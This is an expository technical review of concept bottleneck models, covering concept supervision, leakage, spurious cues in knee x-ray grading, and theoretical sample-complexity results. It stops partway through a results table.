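# Concept supervision: its effect on sample efficiency and on robustness to distribution shift

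## What is concept supervision, and why might it help a model generalise?

Concept supervision means training a machine-learning model on examples labelled with concepts as well as the final answer. Concepts are attributes of the input that people have names for, such as "has a red wing" or "the joint space is narrow". The best-known design that uses these labels is the concept bottleneck model (CBM), which predicts the concepts from the input, then predicts the answer from the predicted concepts alone.

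Much of the interest in CBMs has come from people who want to know why a model gave the answer it did. Since 2020, researchers have also claimed that concept labels help a model generalise, i.e. do well on inputs outside its training data. They say the labels let a model learn from fewer examples and make it rely less on accidental cues, such as the background of a photograph.

### Grading a knee

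In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained networks to grade osteoarthritis in knee x-rays. They used 36,369 observations of 4,172 patients from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study of people who have the disease or are at high risk of it. Radiologists grade such x-rays on the Kellgren-Lawrence scale (compressed here to 0–3) by looking for findings such as bone spurs, a narrowed gap between the bones, and hardened bone near the joint. Koh and colleagues used ten of these findings as concepts.

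Let $x$ be the x-ray, $c=(c_1,\dots,c_k)$ its concept values (so $k=10$) and $y$ the grade. The concept predictor $g$ turns the image into $k$ numbers, $\hat c=g(x)$. The label predictor $f$ turns those numbers into a grade, so the full prediction is $\hat y=f(g(x))$. Turning an ordinary network into such a model only requires resizing one layer to $k$ units and adding a loss term that pulls the $j$-th unit towards the $j$-th concept. At test time the model takes only the image as input, so concept labels are needed only for training.

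Joint training fits both parts at once by minimising

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[L_Y\big(f(g(x^{(i)})),\,y^{(i)}\big)+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{k}L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}),\,c_j^{(i)}\big)\Big]$$

where $i$ runs over the $n$ training examples, $L_Y$ measures the error on the label, $L_{C_j}$ measures the error on concept $j$, and $\lambda>0$ sets how much the concepts count. Independent training fits $g$ to the true concepts and separately fits $f$ on the true concepts, so $f$ receives no predicted concept until test time. Sequential training fits $g$ in the same way, then fits $f$ on the concepts that $g$ predicts.

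As $\lambda$ approaches zero, joint training approaches ordinary training without concepts. Koh and colleagues chose $\lambda=1$ for the knee task and $\lambda=0.01$ for a second task, naming bird species from photographs.

### Extra labels versus the bottleneck

A standard model predicts $y$ from $x$ without using concept labels. A multitask model is also trained to predict the concept labels, but its prediction of $y$ does not pass through the concepts.

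| | Trains on concept labels? | Predicts the label from the concepts alone? | Does correcting a concept change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | no | no | it has no concepts to correct |
| Multitask model | yes | no | no |
| CBM | yes | yes | yes |

The multitask model in the middle row helps explain why a CBM might beat a standard model. The ten extra labels per x-ray may have taught the network better features, in which case a multitask model should improve too. Or the improvement may come from forcing the prediction through ten numbers. Comparing a CBM only with a standard model can't separate these explanations. Koh and colleagues trained a multitask model, and on the full bird dataset it made fewer errors than any CBM or standard model. But they left it out of their robustness test because it does not allow corrections to concepts.

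Hybrid models give the label predictor a direct feed from the image as well as the concepts. Designers add this side channel when the concept set is incomplete, meaning it leaves out information needed to predict the label. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that removing the side channel from such a model can greatly reduce its accuracy. But with the side channel, the predicted label no longer depends on the concepts alone, so these hybrids are not CBMs in the strict sense.

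### Labels for an image or for a class

The knee labels are mostly instance-level. A radiologist scored each x-ray, and two knees with the same grade can have different bone spurs. The bird labels are class-level, meaning that every photograph of a species has the same list of concepts.

The bird list was made because the original annotations were poor. Crowdworkers who were not birders had marked 312 attributes on each of 11,788 photographs, and they disagreed about details such as whether a belly was red or reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each of the 200 species, so if more than half the crows in the data were marked as having black wings, all crows were given that label. They kept the 112 attributes that the majority vote marked as present in at least ten species. As a result, a crow whose wing is out of sight is still labelled "black wing", and females and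 young birds get the labels of their species' majority. Class-level labels also contain no information about how two photographs of the same species differ.

Even the knee labels are not all instance-level. Except for joint-space narrowing, radiologists scored the findings only in participants who at some point had a grade of 2 or more in at least one knee. Koh and colleagues entered zeros for everyone else, as an earlier analysis of the data had done. Those zeros are therefore based on the participants' grades rather than on a check of their x-rays for findings such as spurs.

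### Accidental cues

A spurious correlation is an association in the training data that need not hold when the model is in use. The knee x-rays offer one. Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, trained a network to name the clinical centre that had produced an Osteoarthritis Initiative x-ray, and it was right more than 95% of the time. Patients' outcomes differed between the centres. So a grading network could improve its training score by recognising the centre instead of the disease. (This shows that the cue is there to use. It does not show that any grading model has used it.)

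Distribution shift is any difference between the training data and the data people use the model on. If a hospital outside the study adopts the knee model, its machines and patients will differ from those at the original centres, and whatever the model learned about those centres will stop being useful.

### Intervention and leakage

An intervention replaces a predicted concept value with a corrected one at test time. For example, a radiologist who sees that a predicted bone spur is an image artefact can set that value to "absent", and $f$ recomputes the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by using the recorded labels as corrections. Correcting two concepts cut the root mean square error from above 0.4 to about 0.3 on the 0–3 scale.

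The correction changes a number inside the model and is not evidence about causes in the knee. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may accompany arthritis but does not cause it. Correcting a wrong swelling value can still improve the predicted grade.

Interventions make sense only if each concept score measures the concept it is named after, and leakage is a common reason that it doesn't. Leakage is information about the label that the predicted concept scores carry beyond what the concepts mean. For example, *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model that predicts "male" using a concept called "young", whose score encodes the name of a basketball team. Concept $j$ leaks when the predicted concept has more mutual information with the label than the true concept has, i.e. $I(\hat C_j;Y)>I(C_j;Y)$. *Leakage and Interpretability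 in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) also counts information about other concepts that ends up in a concept's score.

A concept score has room for extra information because the true concept is often a yes or a no, while the score is a real number. Scores of 0.93 and 0.97 both mean "bone spur", and nothing in the joint loss stops the network from using the difference to signal the grade. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) makes the general point that training requires the $j$-th internal value to be sufficient to recover concept $j$, but allows it to encode other information too, even the entire image.

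Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) measured how much this happens on the knee x-rays in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* They trained CBMs with a single concept in the bottleneck and compared each with an "oracle" that predicts the grade from the radiologist's true value for that concept. Across the ten concepts, the oracle's error ranged from 0.59 to 0.80, while the joint CBM's ranged from 0.44 to 0.50. For the tenth concept, the oracle's error was 0.80 and the joint model's was 0.44, which is hard to explain unless the "concept" had become a disguised estimate of the grade. A joint CBM with all ten concepts reached 0.42, so almost any one concept was enough for a joint model to predict the grade nearly as well. Independently trained models stayed close to the oracle (0.79 for the tenth concept), as expected, since their concept predictors never train on the grade.

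Parisini and colleagues trace leakage to several causes, including weak concept supervision (a small $\lambda$) and an incomplete concept set. As an example of an incomplete set, they describe a model that recommends cancer treatment using only concepts from a local biopsy, such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, so training rewards the model for encoding hints about spread in the tumour-grade score. A doctor who corrects that score also removes those hints. Koh and colleagues found something similar in their knee experiments. With $\lambda$ as low as 0.01, replacing predicted concepts with true ones made the predicted grades slightly less accurate.

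One can close the channel by training the two parts independently and rounding each predicted concept to 0 or 1 before $f$ receives it. A low leakage score alone is weaker evidence that the channel is closed. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports almost no leakage for one CBM variant, which leaks little because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts.

Leakage is a worry for generalisation because a bone-spur score that can encode extra information about the grade can also encode the clinical centre.

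### From faces and animals to neural networks

Concept supervision was used before it had that name. In *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009) built a system to decide whether two photographs show the same person. They trained 65 classifiers for attributes such as gender, hair colour and glasses, and a final classifier compared the two photographs' scores. No one in the training pairs appeared in the test pairs, so the system had to generalise to new people. It cut the error rate on a standard benchmark by about 24% compared with the best earlier method. Online workers provided the labels, over 125,000 in total, for less than $5,000.

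In the same year, Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, went further and recognised animals for which they had no training images. A system can learn "striped" or "has hooves" from other animals and then identify a new one from a written list of its attributes. The Institute of Science and Technology Austria's distribution page for the data, *A dataset for Attribute Based Classification* (2009), lists 30,475 images of 50 animal classes, with 85 attribute values for each class rather than each image.

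End-to-end neural networks soon overtook both approaches on accuracy. Attribute models remained in use mainly where a class had few or no examples, and in a few specialised systems, such as one for diagnosing retinal disease. In 2020, Koh and colleagues showed that almost any modern network could be turned into a CBM and stay roughly competitive on accuracy. Many variants have followed. In *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, Sinha and Zhang (2025) identify the human effort of annotating every concept as the main limit on scaling the approach, and describe newer work that uses language models to supply the labels.

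### Two claims and what each assumes

The claim that concept supervision reduces the number of examples needed applies to test data that resemble the training data. When the only label is a grade from 0 to 3, the network must learn which patterns among some 260,000 pixels predict it. Labels for ten findings narrow the search, and $f$ then has only ten inputs to learn from. On the knee data, a sequential CBM trained on about a quarter of the data matched the standard model.

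The case for concept supervision assumes that the concepts contain nearly everything the image reveals about the label, $p(y\mid c,x)=p(y\mid c)$, and that they are easier to learn than the label itself. Almudévar and colleagues think the equation typically fails in real-world data. The knee task fits the assumption well because radiologists use these same findings to assign the grade. Margeloiu and colleagues' oracle had an error of only 0.16 when it received all ten true concepts, so most of the CBM's error of about 0.42 must come from predicting the findings from the image. Where the concepts leave more out, an independently trained CBM has a minimum error that more data cannot reduce, and a jointly trained one can get below it only by leaking. Each x-ray here also has eleven labels, so using fewer examples does not necessarily mean using fewer labels.

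The claim about accidental cues concerns test data in which those cues have changed. A bone spur is a sign of arthritis at every clinical centre, but the look of one centre's x-rays is not. If $f$ receives only the findings, it cannot use the centre as a cue. The first claim could hold for a CBM without this one holding, if the model learns from a quarter of the x-rays but still does badly at a new hospital.

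This protection works only if the relation between concepts and label still holds after the shift and $g$ still reads the concepts correctly. The first condition may not hold for a concept like swelling, which merely accompanies the disease. The argument that $f$ is safe does not cover the second, because $g$ is itself an image network trained on the same x-rays. If spurs are more common at one centre, $g$ can learn to treat the centre as a sign of spurs.

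Koh and colleagues argued that this should be less of a problem with birds, because many species share each attribute, so the attribute appears against many backgrounds even when each species has only one. Their CBMs did make fewer errors than the standard model after the backgrounds changed, but they saw no reason in advance to think "an arbitrary set of concepts c will lead to a more robust model". Kumar and colleagues' face attributes show why. They printed the scores of several attributes for two photographs of the same actress, and most of the scores agreed, but those for "flash" and "shiny skin" were very different. People can name and label both attributes, but both depend on how the picture was taken.

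## When does theory predict that concept labels reduce the number of examples needed?

A method's sample complexity is the number of training examples it needs to reach a given error with high probability. Few theorems about sample complexity deal specifically with CBMs. The most useful one is in an appendix where Koh and colleagues replaced the neural networks with linear regressions, which made the problem simple enough to solve exactly. Much of the other relevant theory comes from related fields, especially work on language models that write out their reasoning.

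### Linear regression with and without concepts

Let the input $x$ be a row of $d$ independent, normally distributed numbers, each with variance $\sigma_X^2$. The $k$ concepts and the label follow

$$c=xB+\varepsilon_C,\qquad y=cb+\varepsilon_Y,$$

where $B$ is a $d\times k$ matrix, $b$ is a column of $k$ weights, and the two noise terms are independent. The noise has variance $\sigma_C^2$ in each concept and $\sigma_Y^2$ in the label. (Koh and colleagues fix the scale by requiring $\lVert b\rVert=1$ and $B^\top B=I$.) In the knee example, $\sigma_C^2$ would measure how much of a finding the x-ray fails to reveal, and $\sigma_Y^2$ how much the grade still varies between knees with identical findings.

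The standard model regresses $y$ on $x$ by least squares. Substituting one equation into the other gives $y=xBb+(\varepsilon_C b+\varepsilon_Y)$, so this model has to estimate the $d$ numbers in $Bb$ from labels whose noise has variance $\sigma_C^2+\sigma_Y^2$. Even a predictor that knew $Bb$ exactly would have a mean squared error of $\sigma_C^2+\sigma_Y^2$. Whatever a trained model adds to that is its excess error, and for the standard model it equals

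$$\frac{d\,(\sigma_C^2+\sigma_Y^2)}{n-d-1}.$$

For large $n$ this is roughly the number of coefficients times the noise, divided by the number of examples.

An independently trained CBM runs two regressions. It regresses $c$ on $x$ to get $\hat B$, regresses $y$ on $c$ to get $\hat b$, and predicts $x\hat B\hat b$. Its coefficients are off by

$$\hat B\hat b-Bb=B(\hat b-b)+(\hat B-B)b+(\hat B-B)(\hat b-b).$$

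Because the noise terms are independent, the average squared errors from these pieces add up. $B(\hat b-b)$ comes from estimating only $k$ weights, and it contributes about $k\sigma_Y^2/n$. $(\hat B-B)b$ comes from the regression on the whole input, and it contributes about $d\sigma_C^2/n$. The product of the two errors shrinks like $1/n^2$, so it drops out when $n$ is large. (The appendix's formula for the product lacks a factor of $k$, which doesn't affect the limit.)

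Dividing by the standard model's excess error gives Koh and colleagues' result. As $n$ grows,

$$\frac{\text{excess error of the CBM}}{\text{excess error of the standard model}}\;\le\;\frac{k\,\sigma_Y^2+d\,\sigma_C^2}{d\,(\sigma_Y^2+\sigma_C^2)}.$$

The exact limit also multiplies $k$ by $\sigma_X^2/(\sigma_X^2+\sigma_C^2)$, which is at most 1.

In the denominator, both kinds of noise are multiplied by $d$ because they affect the standard model's regression on $d$ inputs. In the numerator, the label noise $\sigma_Y^2$ is multiplied by only $k$, because it affects the CBM only when fitting $k$ weights. The concept noise $\sigma_C^2$ is still multiplied by $d$, because it affects the CBM's regression on all $d$ inputs. Concept labels therefore reduce the number of examples needed most when there are few concepts relative to the number of inputs, and when the input determines the concepts more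 precisely than the concepts determine the label.

With $d=100$, $k=10$, $\sigma_Y^2=1$ and $\sigma_C^2=0.1$, the ratio is $(10\times1+100\times0.1)/(100\times1.1)\approx0.18$. Both excess errors fall in proportion to $1/n$ once $n$ is large, so the CBM reaches any given excess error with about 18% of the examples. Swapping the two noise levels raises the ratio to $(10\times0.1+100\times1)/(100\times1.1)\approx0.92$, so the CBM needs only about 8% fewer examples, although the number of concepts and the total noise are unchanged.

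Even in the favourable case, this CBM needs $n>d+1$ examples, as the standard model does, because its concept predictor is a regression on all $d$ inputs.

The knee task looks more like the unfavourable case. Squaring the errors that Margeloiu and colleagues measured gives 0.026 with the true findings and 0.18 with findings predicted from the x-ray. If more data would not remove the difference, then $\sigma_C^2$ is about 0.15 and the formula gives a ratio of at least 0.85. Yet a sequential CBM matched the standard model with about a quarter of that data, so the linear analysis doesn't explain the saving on its own. Either much of the error in predicting the findings would disappear with more x-rays, or concept labels help a deep network in a way that linear regression cannot capture, such as by improving its image features.

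The analogy fits the bird photographs even less well. Each species has one fixed list of concepts, so if no two species share a list, the concepts determine the species exactly. Then $\sigma_Y^2=0$ and the ratio is 1.

### What the linear result assumes

The analysis depends on the concept set being complete, meaning that $x$ affects $y$ only through $c$, and on both relations being linear. The assumption of isotropic inputs (independent, with equal variance) matters less, because least squares can handle correlated inputs, and the upper bound on the ratio still holds if they are normally distributed. Koh and colleagues also used a separate dataset of $n$ examples for each regression. A single dataset with both kinds of label gives the same limit, but each example then has $k+1$ labels.

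The model assumes that $y$ depends on the concept value recorded in the dataset, including the noise $\varepsilon_C$, so $\varepsilon_C$ can't represent annotation error. If an annotator ticks "bone spur" by mistake, the patient's grade doesn't change. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2024), in *A Theoretical design of Concept Sets*, point out that annotation error shrinks the mismeasured concept's weight towards zero and distorts the weights of the other concepts. More data doesn't fix this for an independently trained CBM. Sequential training does in the linear case, because the label predictor learns from predicted concepts, in which random annotation errors have averaged out.

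### When the concepts miss part of the label

Now suppose the concept set is incomplete. Let $y=cb+xa+\varepsilon_Y$, where $xa$ is a part of the label that is in the image but not in the concepts. This term has variance $m=0.05$ and is independent of $xB$, the part of the image that the concepts capture. When $\sigma_X^2=1$, it accounts for a little over 2% of the variance of $y$.

The standard model estimates $Bb+a$ as easily as it estimated $Bb$, so its excess error stays the same. The CBM has no way to predict $xa$, so it has an excess error of at least 0.05 however much data it gets. Keeping only the large terms, the two models are level when

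$$m+\frac{k\sigma_Y^2+d\sigma_C^2}{n}=\frac{d(\sigma_Y^2+\sigma_C^2)}{n},\qquad\text{so}\qquad n\approx\frac{(d-k)\,\sigma_Y^2}{m}.$$

With the favourable noise levels this gives $90\times1/0.05=1{,}800$. The exact finite-sample formulas move the crossover to just over 1,900.

| Training examples | Excess error, standard model | Excess error, CBM with complete concepts | Excess error, CBM with incomplete concepts |
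|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.11 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| 500 | 0.28 | 0.044 | 0.095 |
| 1,900 | 0.061 | 0.010 | 0.061 |
| 10,000 | 0.011 | 0.002 | 0.052 |

With 200 examples, the 0.05 that the concepts miss is small compared with the standard model's excess error of 1.11. With 10,000 examples, it makes up nearly all of the CBM's excess error, and the standard model's excess error is only a little over a fifth of the CBM's. The standard model overtakes the CBM with fewer examples if the concepts miss more or the label is less noisy. If the two noise levels are swapped, it does so with fewer than 300.

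With the same concepts and the same task, an experiment at a single sample size can therefore find that concept labels help or that they hurt, depending on the size. Leakage or a side channel can bring a model's error below the floor, so the crossover applies only to models with neither.

### When the concept predictor comes for free

The $d\sigma_C^2/n$ term arises because Koh and colleagues' CBM has to learn its concept predictor. Many newer CBMs skip this step by using a pretrained network such as CLIP, which maps images and text to vectors in a shared space. The word "striped" corresponds to a direction in that space, and an image's concept score is how far its vector points in that direction.

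Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar analysed this situation. The input $x$ is a $d$-dimensional embedding from an isotropic distribution, the label is exactly $y=\omega_*x$ with no noise, and there are $n\le d$ examples. Their baseline fits the label to the whole embedding, choosing the shortest weight vector that agrees with the data. If $\omega_*$ has length 1, the baseline's average squared error is $R_b=1-n/d$. It starts at 1 and reaches zero when there are as many examples as dimensions. Their Theorem 1 gives the error of a model with $k$ concepts as

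$$R_C=\left(1-\frac{n(d-k)}{(d+2)(d-1)}\right)R_b+n\left(\frac1d+\frac{d-n}{(d+2)(d-1)}\right)m,$$

where $m$ is the squared length of the part of $\omega_*$ that lies outside the concept directions. They call this misspecification, and it plays the same role as the missing 0.05 above.

If $m=0$, the concept model always has the lower error, and the gap widens with fewer concepts. But $m$ is multiplied by a factor that grows with $n$, from about $2/d$ with one example to 1 when $n=d$. For $d=100$ and $k=10$, the formula gives the concept model the lower error with one example as long as $m$ is below about 0.45. The limit falls to 0.30 with 50 examples and 0.08 with 90. They advise choosing a small set of concepts that still covers nearly everything relevant to the label. In their experiments with everyday photographs, CBMs also had their largest advantage when data were scarce.

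The proof, however, describes a slightly different model from the one in the theorem. Let $X$ be the matrix of training inputs, $Y$ the labels, $C$ the matrix of concept directions, and $^\dagger$ the pseudoinverse, which solves least-squares problems. A CBM fits the label to the concept scores $CX$, so its weights are $Y(CX)^\dagger$. The appendix replaces $(CX)^\dagger$ with $X^\dagger C^\dagger$, but the two are not equal in general. Since $YX^\dagger$ is the baseline's weight vector, the resulting formula describes a model that projects the baseline's weights onto the concept directions without refitting to the concept scores.

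With $d=10$, one concept, one training example and $m=0$, the formula gives $(1-\tfrac{1}{12})\times0.9=0.825$. Direct calculation gives the same value for projection. If $t$ is the squared cosine of the angle between the training example and the concept direction, projecting the baseline's weights leaves an error of $(1-t)^2$, which averages $1-\tfrac{2}{10}+\tfrac{3}{120}=0.825$. Refitting leaves no error, because the label is an exact multiple of the single concept score and one example is enough to determine that multiple.

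So the formula can greatly understate what a real CBM gains. With normally distributed inputs, $d=100$, $k=10$, $m=0.05$ and $n=50$ examples, the baseline's error is 0.50 and the formula gives 0.31. A label predictor refitted on the ten scores has an error of $m\big(1+\tfrac{k}{n-k-1}\big)\approx0.063$, though this error becomes very large when $n$ is only just above $k$ and the concepts miss something. The advice to use few concepts that miss little still holds, but the exact rate in the theorem doesn't apply to a CBM that trains its label predictor on concept scores.

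### Classes with no examples at all

A standard model can't learn to name a class that is missing from its training data, however many examples of other classes it gets. Lampert and colleagues showed with animals that attributes make this possible. In the same year, Palatucci, Pomerleau and colleagues (2009), in *Zero-shot Learning with Semantic Output Codes*, studied the problem in the PAC ("probably approximately correct") framework, which is used to work out how many examples guarantee a small error with high probability. They gave conditions under which a classifier can accurately predict new classes from a knowledge base of the classes' properties.

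Concept labels can reduce the number of examples needed for the same basic reason that error-correcting codes work. If every two classes differ in at least ten attributes, a predictor that gets up to four attributes wrong still produces a list closer to the right class's list than to any other.

This requires attribute predictors that work on animals they have never seen, and someone who knows the new animal's attributes in advance. The species' attribute lists must also differ in enough places. If two species differ in only one attribute, a wrong prediction of that attribute is enough to confuse them, however many training examples there are.

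### Labels for parts of a driving system

Concept labels are one kind of intermediate label, and there is theory about other kinds. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016), in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, argued that a self-driving system trained as one network can need exponentially more examples than one built from meaningful parts, such as a vehicle detector.

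Their argument is about very rare failures. If a system fails on a fraction $2\epsilon$ of inputs, the first failure appears after about $1/(2\epsilon)$ inputs on average. With far fewer inputs, nobody can tell a failure rate of $2\epsilon$ from one of $\epsilon$. So just checking that an end-to-end system is safe enough takes on the order of $1/\epsilon$ examples.

Now suppose that an accident happens only if $T$ parts fail at once, e.g. both the camera and the radar miss a car, and that the parts fail nearly independently. Specifically, if part $t$ usually fails with probability $p_t$, it fails with probability at most $c\,p_t$ when the others have failed. Then the chance of an accident is at most $c^T p_1p_2\cdots p_T$. With three parts, failure rates of one in a million and $c=1.1$, that is about $1.3\times10^{-18}$. By their bound, around 16 million examples without a failure are enough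 to certify such rates for all three parts with 95% confidence, while checking the whole system directly would take on the order of $10^{18}$ examples.

This gives little support to CBMs. The driving system has redundant parts, while a CBM usually needs most of its concepts to be right, and one misread finding can change a grade. A single network also reads all the findings from the same x-ray, so a blurry image can cause several errors at once. Near-independence is hard to check because estimating $c$ requires examples in which the parts fail together, and these are too rare to observe. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also assume that the system almost never fails while all its parts are working, which is another form of the completeness assumption.

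### Labels for the steps of a computation

Several theorems from 2025 and 2026 concern chain-of-thought supervision, in which the training data contain the intermediate steps of a computation as well as its answer. Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) define the basic problem in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*. An unknown rule takes a string of symbols and appends one more. It does this $T$ times, and the last symbol is the answer. One learner is trained only on inputs and answers, while another is trained on inputs and all $T$ symbols. At test time, both must predict only the answer.

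The number of examples each learner needs depends on the VC dimension $D$ of the set of possible rules, which is the largest number of inputs on which those rules can produce every pattern of yes-or-no outputs. Joshi and colleagues showed that a number of examples proportional to $D\,T$ is always enough for the answers-only learner. Some sets of rules also require that many. For these sets, any answers-only learner given fewer than $DT/2$ examples will fail on some rule, meaning that with probability at least 0.8 it will be wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. A learner who sees the steps needs only about $D\log T$ examples.

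Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) removed the $\log T$ in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, so the number of examples needed when the steps are visible no longer depends on the length of the chain. They also showed that the number needed with only the answers can grow at essentially any rate between constant and linear in $T$. So seeing the steps can reduce the number of examples needed by a factor that grows with the length of the chain, or by hardly anything, depending on the set of rules.

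These results assume that the steps are complete and correct, and that a single candidate rule produced all of them. Seeing the steps helps so much because a chain of 1,000 steps then contains 1,000 worked examples of one rule. In a CBM, the concept predictor and label predictor are different functions, and a radiologist's note about a bone spur is an example only for the concept predictor. Joshi and colleagues also discuss chains in which each step has its own rule, which is the setting closest to a CBM. There, the number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to $T$ even when the learner sees every step, and about $D\,T\log T$ examples are enough when it sees none. The worst-case guarantees with and without intermediate labels therefore differ by at most a logarithmic factor in this setting.

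### How much a concept label is worth

Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, allow the intermediate label to be any extra observation, so their theorem also covers concept labels. Take a finite set $H$ of candidate models, each of which outputs concepts and an answer, and suppose that one of them, $h_*$, is right about everything. Training has to rule out every candidate whose answers are wrong on more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of inputs. Without concept labels, an example may expose such a candidate with a probability of only about $\epsilon$. With them, an example exposes it if either its answer or its concepts are wrong. Altabaa and colleagues define

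$$I(\epsilon)=\inf_h\;-\log\Pr\big[h\text{ and }h_*\text{ agree on both the concepts and the answer}\big],$$

where $h$ ranges over the candidates with an answer error above $\epsilon$. A bad candidate survives $m$ examples with probability at most $e^{-mI(\epsilon)}$. Adding this up over all candidates shows that

$$m=\frac{\log|H|+\log(1/\delta)}{I(\epsilon)}$$

examples are enough to rule out all the bad ones with probability $1-\delta$. The usual formula has $\epsilon$ in place of $I(\epsilon)$.

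For example, suppose every candidate that gets more than 1% of answers wrong also gets some concept wrong on at least half of all inputs. Then $I(0.01)$ is at least $\log2\approx0.69$, and one example with concept labels replaces about 70 without them. Altabaa and colleagues also prove a lower bound. With fewer than $\log(1/\delta)/I(\epsilon)$ examples, with probability at least $\delta$ some bad candidate still looks identical to $h_*$.

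$I(\epsilon)$ is never smaller than $\epsilon$, so under these assumptions concept labels can't hurt. But they may not help. If $H$ pairs every possible concept predictor with every possible answer predictor, narrowing down the concept predictor doesn't narrow down the answer predictor. The same would be true of a multitask model whose two outputs shared no features, so any benefit from concept labels in a multitask model must come from what the outputs share.

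A CBM predicts the answer from the concepts, but two CBMs with the same concept predictor and different label predictors agree on every concept, so only the answers can distinguish them. An example with concept labels is therefore no more useful for choosing a label predictor than one with only the answer. The reduction in examples has to come from having few candidate label predictors, which is another form of the $k/d$ reduction in the linear analysis.

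The guarantee also disappears if no candidate fits the concept labels. Altabaa and colleagues describe a case in which some candidate gets every answer right, but every candidate gets the intermediate labels wrong on every input. A learner that counts an example as correct only if both the answer and the intermediate labels match gives every candidate the same zero score, so it would do better to ignore the intermediate labels. Class-level bird labels create a mild version of this problem, because they can list a black wing for a photo in which the wing is out of view and no network can see it.

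Real concept labels often have some randomness. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel, 2026) studies chains whose steps are random draws, so seeing a step reveals one draw from a distribution but not the underlying probability. No general rule then relates the numbers of examples needed to reach the same accuracy when learning one step, learning from whole chains and learning from answers alone. Each number can exceed the one before it by an arbitrarily large factor. A general comparison is possible if the accuracies are allowed to differ.

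They also analyzed a case where the rule is a logistic regression on the last $d$ symbols and the chain has $d^2$ steps. Leaving out logarithmic factors, a learner needs at most about $d/\epsilon$ examples with the steps and about $d^2/\epsilon$ without. Efficient algorithms exist for learning from the steps, but none exist for learning from answers alone if, as cryptographers commonly assume, learning parity functions from noisy data is hard. Intermediate labels can therefore help even when data is plentiful.

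In all these theorems, the learner is allowed to ignore the intermediate labels, which a CBM can't do. Doron-Arad and colleagues mention sets of rules in which a single step is arbitrarily hard to learn although the final answer is always 0. A learner that only has to predict the answer needs no examples, while a model that had to learn the steps first would need many. A CBM could have the same problem if its concepts are harder to learn than the label, which is a reason to separate the value of the concept labels from the value of the bottleneck.

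### Why a smaller upper bound is not a smaller error

Koh and colleagues compared exact errors, and Joshi and colleagues proved that some problems need $DT/2$ examples without the steps. Two recent arguments about CBMs compare only upper bounds, which are guarantees that an error is no larger than some number.

Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, add a penalty to CBM training that limits how much information the concept scores carry about the image. They argue that this improves generalisation, using a PAC-Bayes bound. Let $P$ be a probability distribution over the network's weights chosen before training, and $Q$ the distribution after training on $N$ examples. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

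$$R(Q)\le\hat R(Q)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\log(2\sqrt N/\delta)}{2N}},$$

where $R$ is the true error, $\hat R$ is the error on the training data, and $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ measures how far training has moved the distribution. Call the right-hand side for an ordinary CBM $B_{\text{CBM}}$. Their theorem states that the penalised model's true error is at most $B_{\text{CBM}}-\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is positive if the penalty is small enough.

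But the ordinary CBM's true error may be far below $B_{\text{CBM}}$. Suppose the ordinary CBM has an error of 0.10 and a bound of 0.40, while the penalised one has an error of 0.15 and a bound of 0.30. Both bounds are correct, but the penalised model has the larger error despite its smaller bound. To prove that the penalty helps, one would have to show that the ordinary CBM's error is above some number and the penalised model's error is below it.

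Bounds of this kind can be very loose for neural networks. With 5,000 examples and a KL of 10,000, the square root is about 1, which makes the bound uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1.

The proof also has a gap before the comparison. The penalty reduces the information in the concept scores, and the proof assumes this also reduces the KL term, because the KL term is an upper bound on that information. But reducing a quantity doesn't necessarily reduce an upper bound on it, so the proof doesn't establish that the penalised model has the smaller bound.

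Their experiments give mixed support. On the bird photographs, the penalty raised a jointly trained CBM's accuracy from 70.8% to about 72.7%. On a set of animal photographs, one version of the penalty lowered an independently trained CBM's accuracy from 83.6% to 82.3%.

Huang, Lai and Yue (2026), in *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, make a similar argument for a penalty that sorts a network's filters (its learned feature detectors) into groups that respond alike. Their bound is the training error plus a term that grows with the capacity of the set of models (roughly, how many different patterns those models can fit). Restricting the filters leaves a smaller set of models, which can have lower capacity. If the capacity term falls by more than the training error rises, the bound tightens. Huang and colleagues don't quantify either change, and they state that lower capacity doesn't guarantee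 better accuracy by itself.

Both arguments also compare one CBM with another, so even with the missing lower bounds, they would not show whether a CBM needs fewer examples than a standard model.

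## Do concept labels save training examples in practice?

Concept labels save training examples in some tasks. Koh and colleagues retrained their models on random samples of different sizes, and the sequential CBM succeeded with about a quarter of the knee x-rays. The labels helped little on the bird photographs. The joint CBM was slightly more accurate than the standard model when photographs were scarce, but the sequential and independent CBMs were less accurate than the standard model at every sample size.

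The knee training set contained 21,340 x-rays, so a quarter is about 5,300. The full set came from 2,456 people, an average of almost nine x-rays each, because each knee could be x-rayed at up to five visits. If everyone contributed equally, a random quarter of the x-rays would still include about 92% of the people. So the experiment doesn't show that a hospital could recruit a quarter as many patients and do as well.

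Koh and colleagues also kept the settings, such as the learning rate, that had worked best on the full dataset. Retuning at each dataset size might have helped either model, so "a quarter" is a rough figure.

### Did the labels help, or the bottleneck?

The sample-size test left out the multitask model, so it can't show whether the saving came from the labels or from the bottleneck. Koh and colleagues did train all the models on the full datasets, with these results:

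| Model | Knee grade, root mean square error | Birds, share misidentified |
|---|---|---|
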